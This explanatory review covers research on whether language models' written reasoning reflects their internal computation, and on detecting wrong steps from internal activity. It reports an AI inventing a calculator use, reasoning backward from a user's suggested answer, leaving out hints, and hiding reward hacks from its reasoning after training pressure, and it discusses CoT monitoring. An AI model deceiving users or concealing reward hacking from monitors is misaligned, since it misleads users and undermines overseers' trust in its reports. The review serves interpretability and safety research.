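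A low score may not mean that a step was useless. Early in a long solution, both probabilities may be close to 0 because the model can't give the answer yet, whether the step is right or wrong. If a later step contains an earlier step's result, deleting the earlier step does no harm, even if the model needed it to write the later one. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, where both problems seem likely.

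In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each written step without changing the text. They had small Qwen3 models continue their own solutions 50 times from each step, and counted how often the models reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error raised this share from about 52 to 94 percent, while a similar-looking check earlier in the solution had no effect. Solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, almost always contained at least one step that made a clear difference, but solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems did so less often.

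This method finds the steps where the outcome is in doubt. Suppose a model adds ten numbers in writing and never makes a mistake. All 50 continuations from every step would reach the right total, so no step would seem to matter, even if the model couldn't add the numbers without writing. The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' conclusion that better models have effectively solved more problems before they start writing. The continuations include all the writing still to come, so they show that success is likely from the start but don't show that the model already has the answer.

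### How far difficulty explains the results

Difficulty accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Qwen3-4B can usually choose a tool without reasoning, and the text it writes rarely changes the choice. A chain of equations or a maths question more often requires results that the model doesn't have at the start. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. On a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, probes could read the model's final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text became better indicators of the final answer at about the same rate.

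One part of the rule follows almost directly from how transformers work. If a model can't get an answer in one pass but gets it right after writing, the writing must have contributed something. In principle, the contribution could be just the extra passes. But the experiment with dots is evidence against this for the 2023 model, and a single written "B = 5" raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.8 to 99.5 percent.

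The evidence that written steps are redundant on easy problems is weaker, because a model that can answer in one pass may still use the steps when it writes them. Qwen2.5-7B could solve most of the two-equation problems without writing B, but when it did write the steps, its answer depended on them. Researchers therefore still have to test whether the steps are redundant, even on easy problems.

Written steps seem to matter most when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass but within reach once the model can write. Datta and colleagues included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which accuracy was only 5.2 percent. The answer never changed on 39 percent of these questions, and about half of the reasoning came after the last change. On problems from the 2026 AIME, where accuracy was 73 percent, only 16 percent of the reasoning came after the last change.

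That range differs between models. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to have the answer available earlier on the same questions. Training can also shift the range, as with the two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. A stronger model may therefore not need steps that Gemma-2-9B or Qwen3-4B requires.

Most of these comparisons label a whole dataset easy or hard, and some judge difficulty by how well the model does when it can write out its steps. A better test would first identify which problems the model can solve without writing steps and which it can't, then alter the written steps in each group separately. It should also prevent the model from recomputing the altered step, which may have made the steps in GSM8K look unnecessary.

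## When the written explanation differs from the calculation

A model's written explanation may describe its internal calculation incorrectly, even if its answer depends on the steps it writes. The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which doesn't match the calculation it performed.

Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The attribution graph instead shows the two paths described earlier, one for the rough total and one for the last digit. That graph was for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", so the researchers built a second one for the conversation. They found the same groups of features, so the chat format had not made Haiku switch to the method it described.

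Part of the description is close to what happened, because Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5. But as far as the graph shows, the 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate, not from a carry.

The difference affects which mistakes a user should expect. Adding 32 + 47 column by column involves no carry, so a forgotten carry can't make the tens digit wrong. A model that takes the tens digit from an estimate could still answer 69 or 89 if the estimate were off by more than 5.

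### Where the explanation comes from

Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance. Training text contains many worked examples in which somebody carries the 1, so training rewards the model for predicting those words. For the sum itself, training rewards only a high probability for 95, regardless of how the model calculates it.

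Neither process compares the explanation with the model's internal activity. If the next words on a page are "carry the 1", predicting an accurate report of the estimate and the look-up would raise the prediction error. The model may be able to access this information, since attention heads can read the positions where the features were active, but ordinary text doesn't train the model to report it. Anthropic offers this only as a possible reason for the mismatch and did not test it. One test would be to train a model on text that describes a different method.

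Haiku wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help, because later forward passes can use it. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then used those results, its written steps would have followed the school method. Even then, the text would not show how the model got from "6 + 9" to "15".

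### Three calculations traced through the reasoning

The same researchers examined three cases in which Haiku wrote its reasoning before the answer. In each case, they built an attribution graph for an intermediate value in that reasoning.

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph contains features for the square root of 64, which lead to the 8 in 0.8. The written step matches this computation, so the researchers call the reasoning faithful.

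The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't easily calculate. It gave a value and said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of giving an answer without caring whether it is true. The false claim about the calculator is stronger evidence of this than the lack of a visible calculation, because the graph is incomplete. It could have missed, for instance, Haiku favouring digits that are common in cosines. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all values from −1 to 1 were equally likely.

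The third prompt used the same cosine but added that the user had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gives 4. The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.755. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the suggested 4 and the 5 by which Haiku was about to multiply:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The model started from 4 and worked backward to a cosine that would lead to it, but its written explanation presents the steps in the opposite order. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning.

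To test this account, the researchers suppressed each important group of features in the graph. Haiku's response moved away from 0.8 when they suppressed the features for 4, for 5, for dividing by 5 or for the result of the division. Because these tests changed the model's output, they are better evidence than the graph alone.

The researchers also varied the suggested answer in the cosine and square root problems. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square root problem, it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing. Varying the suggestion doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it shows that the suggestion controls the result in the cosine problem. The graph shows that it does so through a division that appears nowhere in the text.

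The researchers chose these examples with a clear guess about what they would find. All three come from one small model released in 2024, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often. The graphs also can't show why Haiku used the suggestion, because they don't trace attention.

Researchers outside Anthropic have done little comparable tracing. Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two Pythia models while they worked on GSM8K problems, with and without written reasoning. Copying a small set of features from the run with reasoning into the run without it made the answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion weights, but not reliably in the one with 70 million. The larger model's features evidently carry information useful for the answer. The experiment doesn't show that each written step matches a step in the model's internal calculation, and Pythia 2.8B is weak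 at arithmetic.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most measurements of how often written reasoning differs from the model's computation use only the model's outputs. Researchers add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes, and read the reasoning for any mention of the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biases to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that their answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the bias.

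Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers changed by the hint

Young reports rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily a complete one.

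Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion weights. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by a person, as in the cosine problem, the average rate was 53.9 percent.

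These percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is too large for the choice of method to explain.

A keyword search found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers to the user. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a short summary that omits most of the reasoning, including mentions of the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer learns much less about the hint.

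Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared written reasoning with internal activity on questions of this type. They trained probes on the residual stream to identify answers that a hint had influenced, including cases where this is hard to tell from the text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports their finding that probes applied before the model wrote anything predicted whether it used a hint about as well as a second language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. Some of the information missing from the text is therefore present inside the model that wrote it.

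The hint experiments measure how often a model leaves out the hint when it explains its answer. A model that leaves it out may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly, and most of the questions don't involve arithmetic. So if a model mentions the hint 25 percent of the time, that doesn't mean three quarters of its written calculations are made up.

### Mismatches without a planted hint

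*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, with the correct explanation that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its explanation was that the two places were too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. A reader might accept either explanation on its own, because the problem appears only when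 the two are compared.

The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the wrong answers fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. These are some of the results:

| Model | Pairs that met the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
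| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

The models that reason at length mostly did better. The lowest figure makes Claude look somewhat better than it was, because with the smaller allowance it more often declined to answer for lack of information. The questions were deliberately hard, comparing little-known things with similar values, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

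A contradictory pair doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first. Arcuschin and colleagues admit that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might lead to a different answer. But they could partly read from the model's internal activity whether it leaned towards yes or no before it began reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, likewise conclude that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

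For mathematics, Arcuschin and colleagues used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American university competition. One asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but the solution contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step to be clearly invalid.

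The claimed examination resembles Haiku's claimed use of a calculator, except that this time the final answer is right. The evidence is less direct because nobody traced the computation. The model may have made an honest mistake when writing and noticed it only when asked to check. An earlier version of the paper says the researchers could not rule this out.

That earlier version also looked for silent corrections, where one written step contains an error but a later step uses the correct value, so the model must have used a different number from the one it wrote. In five models without extended reasoning, such corrections occurred in at most 0.12 percent of correct answers on GSM8K and between 0.44 and 2.07 percent on the harder MATH problems. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised some of the answers.

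The rate for grade-school word problems is low, but the method detects only text that contradicts itself. It would not flag Haiku's account of 36 + 59, because every line is correct arithmetic.

### When training acts on the written reasoning

Training can also widen the gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for "reward hacks", solutions that score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

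During training, words associated with reward hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking appeared 26 percent more often in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The other figures suggest that the share of silent hacks rose mainly because silent hacks became more common, not because openly discussed ones became rarer. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent. If the total rose by 26 percent, it made 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. These counts are only illustrative, because the 26 percent refers to features of the solutions, not to the number of hacks. Still, anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while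 the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This supports the view that pressure on the text caused the change, although two runs are a small sample.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several similar accidents at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Whether the exposure made the reasoning less accurate depends on what the reward function favoured.

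### What imperfect reasoning text is still good for

One reply is that reasoning text can be useful without mirroring the internal computation, as long as it is related closely enough to what the model does. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* gives evidence for this. In the study, a second language model read the reasoning of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, as o3-mini worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacks than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the second model was GPT-4o, a weaker model.

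What the text contains is better evidence than what it leaves out. If a model writes that it is working backwards from the user's answer, that is good reason to distrust the result. Silence tells a reader much less. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a hint changed an answer, and the model never mentions a hint it didn't use. If it mentions 25 percent of the hints it does use, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, then silence lowers the chance only to

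0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 43 percent

At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of 89.9 percent, silence would lower it to about 9 percent. In the earlier version of their paper, Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

Whether a written explanation matches the model's internal calculation often matters less in mathematics, because a reader can check the solution whatever process produced it. The steps Haiku gave for 36 + 59 prove that the sum is 95, and a reader can see the gap in the Putnam solution. The match matters more when a reader can't check a step from the text, as with the cosine, or when someone wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem.

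The reply also depends on three conditions. The task has to be hard enough that the model needs its written steps, as discussed in the previous section. The reader needs the full reasoning, not just the final answer, because the answers in Young's study rarely mentioned the hints. And training must not reward the model for making its reasoning look good, because that may improve the text without improving the behaviour.

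A model could also shape its reasoning without any such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. This ability makes the absence of a suspicious sentence less informative, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

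Finally, the reasoning has to take place in the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". This generally means sending the vectors through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Such a model can do more of a calculation between written words, so even an accurate chain of thought may contain less of that calculation.

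*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it examined treat written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. It recommends continuing to use the text for communication, but testing it against the model's internals, for example with activation patching, before treating it as an explanation. For the cosine problem, that test revealed a division by 5 that was not in the text.

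## Detecting wrong steps from the model's internal activity

The text of a solution can misdescribe the calculation behind it, so a model's internal activity might reveal mistakes that the text doesn't. A detector could then flag a wrong step without redoing the arithmetic, either by looking for the right result inside the model or by learning what the activity looks like when a step goes wrong.

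### Right answers behind wrong ones

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for the correct answer in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They gave it sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded the vector at the equals sign. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit. This digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors the model made on about 320,000 sums.

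Using 800 sums, split evenly between right and wrong answers, researchers trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. One probe design uses the digit circles described earlier. In the last few layers, this design and two others were about 90 percent accurate or better for both digits. A design that treated the digits as points along a straight line failed.

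If one probe reads 7 and the other reads 8, the answer is probably wrong. Sun and colleagues also trained a single probe to predict errors directly. Most of these detectors were right more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

At layer 5, probes could already read the operands' digits with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but they could read the correct result only much deeper in the network. This suggests that the probes weren't simply doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the right result that the model doesn't fully use. The detector may instead recognise sums that are likely to go wrong. The model gets only about 1 percent of these sums wrong, so the failures may well have something in common.

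The researchers then applied detectors trained on plain sums to GSM8K problems that need only addition. When the model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, detector accuracy was about 85 percent. When it could reason in its own words, the best detector reached 72 percent.

Getting the model to fix an error was harder than finding it. The detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps and mistakenly flagged 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, the researchers added a remark that it looked suspicious and had the model redo it. This corrected only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 percent), though it did no harm to the correct ones.

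### Why small models accept a wrong sum

Language models that can work out the right result often fail to notice a wrong one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines why in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. Each prompt contained a one-step word problem and a solution, and the model had to judge whether the solution was valid. In one flawed solution, the equation is 5 + 8 = 13, but the final answer is 16 apples. In another, the equation is 5 + 8 = 16, but the final answer is 13 apples. In the hardest version, both are 16.

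| Model | Error in one place | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59–61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86–88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89–90% | 41% |

(A model scored only if it rejected the flawed solution and also accepted the correct version.)

All four models were always right when they had to complete the equation themselves. But to judge a solution, they relied heavily on attention heads that compare the number in the equation with the number in the final answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these "consistency heads" are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. When the two numbers match, for example when both are 16, the model usually accepts the solution. When the researchers gave six of these heads amplified attention patterns from a prompt with mismatched numbers, the model rejected solutions in which both numbers were wrong much more often.

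The correct result, 13, becomes readable only in higher layers, too late for the comparison to use it. To make it available earlier, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the residual stream in layer 1 at the second digit. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on doubly wrong solutions by about 81 percentage points, and similar changes clearly helped two of the other three models.

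Phi-3-Mini also fits this explanation. It was the only model in which probes could read the correct result fairly well in the middle layers, and it was the best at catching doubly wrong solutions. The sums involved only two one-digit numbers, though, and larger models may check solutions differently. The weakness can also be reduced, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

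### Attribution graphs of right and wrong steps

Circuit studies mostly use problems that a model gets right, so the circuits they find may leave out whatever causes mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, but when the full model chose the wrong person, the circuit made the same mistake only 15 percent of the time. A detector probably has to learn from examples of errors to recognise them.

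In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector on attribution graphs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote out step-by-step solutions to true-or-false expressions, nested arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. The researchers built one graph for each step, starting from its last token, in broadly the same way as Anthropic's researchers had for Haiku.

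They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers. Some summarize the whole graph, including the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Others measure how strongly the features activate, how much they influence the output and how they are spread across the layers. The rest describe how the graph is connected, including the density of its connections and the length of the shortest paths from the prompt to the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

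The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best method using only the output | Linear probe | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 58.8 | 52.9 | 75.9 |
| Nested arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 54.2 | 92.5 |
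| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 55.9 | 70.2 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but their advantage over probes may be smaller than it looks. Zhao and colleagues gave their probes the average vector over a whole step, whereas Sun and colleagues read the vector at the equals sign, just before the result.

A graph built at the last token of a finished step traces the calculation behind what the model writes next, so it isn't a direct record of how the model calculated that step's result. When the researchers built the graph just before the step, the AUROC fell to 86.0 on arithmetic and stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. Much of the signal that a step would be wrong was therefore available before the model wrote it.

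On arithmetic, the activation and influence figures mattered most. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 88.3, while removing the layout figures lowered it only to 90.9. The classifier doesn't use the meanings of the features, so it doesn't check, for example, whether an addition feature is active when the step requires addition.

This may be one reason it transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best method that uses only the output. After training on true-or-false expressions, it scored 44.4, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored nearly all the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can cover several tasks if it has labelled examples of each. *Where Does Reasoning Break* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) reports a similar problem with a detector that follows how the vectors change from step to step.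 One version transferred well to other models and datasets, but it needs labels for the solutions it examines. The version without labels, the only one usable in practice, did not transfer well.

### Two steps corrected through one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98 and ending with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

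In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9) and treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction, writing −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

In both cases, the model chose the wrong operation but carried it out correctly. These experiments show that the features affect the choice of operation. They give less evidence about why the model chose wrongly, because a feature in the last layer may only promote the word "multiply" after earlier layers have made the decision. A person also had to pick each feature and decide whether to weaken or strengthen it. Two selected examples don't show how often such changes would correct a wrong step.

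### Longer reasoning and larger models

Most later studies try to predict whether a whole solution will fail, which is easier than finding the wrong step. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using competition-style maths problems. On new problems, the probes had an AUROC of 95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 85 for a seven-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

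The 72-billion-weight model scored highest, at 98, in a test that held out each part of the 100 training problems in turn. But it solved only 33 percent of its problems, compared with 53 percent for the three-billion-weight model. Its failures may have been easy to detect for reasons other than its mathematics, such as unfinished answers.

A probe can also score well just by detecting hard problems. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In several ordinary models, the wrong solutions got higher error scores. In the DeepSeek-trained model they did not, but only 14 problems were available for that comparison.

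The probes didn't help the models much. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, choosing the solution with the lowest error score gave 62 percent accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75 percent. Always having the model try again lowered accuracy by three points.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked where a solution goes wrong. They studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which reason at length before answering. From many points in each failed solution, they had the model continue several times and measured how often it still reached the right answer. The fatal step is the one after which this share stays at or below 10 percent:

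t = first step for which max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …) ≤ 0.1

Vₜ is the estimated chance of success after step t. By this definition, a mistake that the model later corrects is not fatal.

A probe that predicted whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 81 in both models. A classifier that used only simple properties of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 77 to 78. In the larger model, the probe rated 81 percent of the solutions with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong.

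The researchers tested whether their probes could locate the fatal step better than a rule that ignores the content and always picks a point a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning. No single probe did. Averaging five probes helped under one of two training settings, so the vectors may contain some information about the location. The labels are also noisy because they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations at each point. A tool for finding the wrong step in long reasoning would have to do much better than these probes.

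### False alarms

Most written steps are correct, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than useful warnings. Suppose that Sun and colleagues' detector handles right and wrong sums equally well, at 90 percent accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report how many correct steps their classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the errors. At the natural error rates, 10,000 steps would give roughly:

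| Detector | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain sums | 94 | 10 | 990 |
| Graph classifier, nested arithmetic | 114 | 6 | 3,660 |
| Graph classifier, GSM8K | 627 | 33 | 7,440 |

On GSM8K, the classifier would flag about four out of five steps. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

The graph method takes far more computation than a probe. A probe does a small calculation on a vector that the model has already produced. The graph method needs trained features for every layer, which Zhao and colleagues produced on 32 high-end processors, and a new graph for each step. They describe it as a research tool that takes orders of magnitude too much computation for routine checking.

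### What a calculator can and can't check

A calculator is the better choice for checking the arithmetic itself, because it needs no training examples and works on models whose weights are unpublished. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) introduces a checker that picks out equations while a model is writing and compares the two sides numerically. If they differ, the checker adds a remark giving both values, and the model continues from there. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

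On symbolic maths problems, this raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2 to 48.2 percent for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4 to 24.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6 to 7 percent more tokens.

The checker tests each equation separately, so it can't detect whether the equation belongs in the solution. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail to catch misread problems and wrong strategies. It would accept 7 × 14 = 98 in the example above. It would also accept every line of the kennel solution, even though that solution left out the number of dogs, and the kiwi sum in which a distractor clause led the model to subtract five.

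Internal detectors would be most useful for errors like these. The two corrected expressions suggest that attribution graphs can sometimes reveal them. The GSM8K labels also counted a wrong choice of operation as an error, but the GSM8K score of 70.2 combines such errors with arithmetic slips, so it doesn't show how well the classifier detects either kind.

Those labels came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which read each step along with the problem and the correct final answer. The obvious alternative for catching wrong operations is therefore to have a second model read the text. In ordinary use, that second model wouldn't have the correct answer and would probably make more mistakes, so the first model's internal activity could still help.
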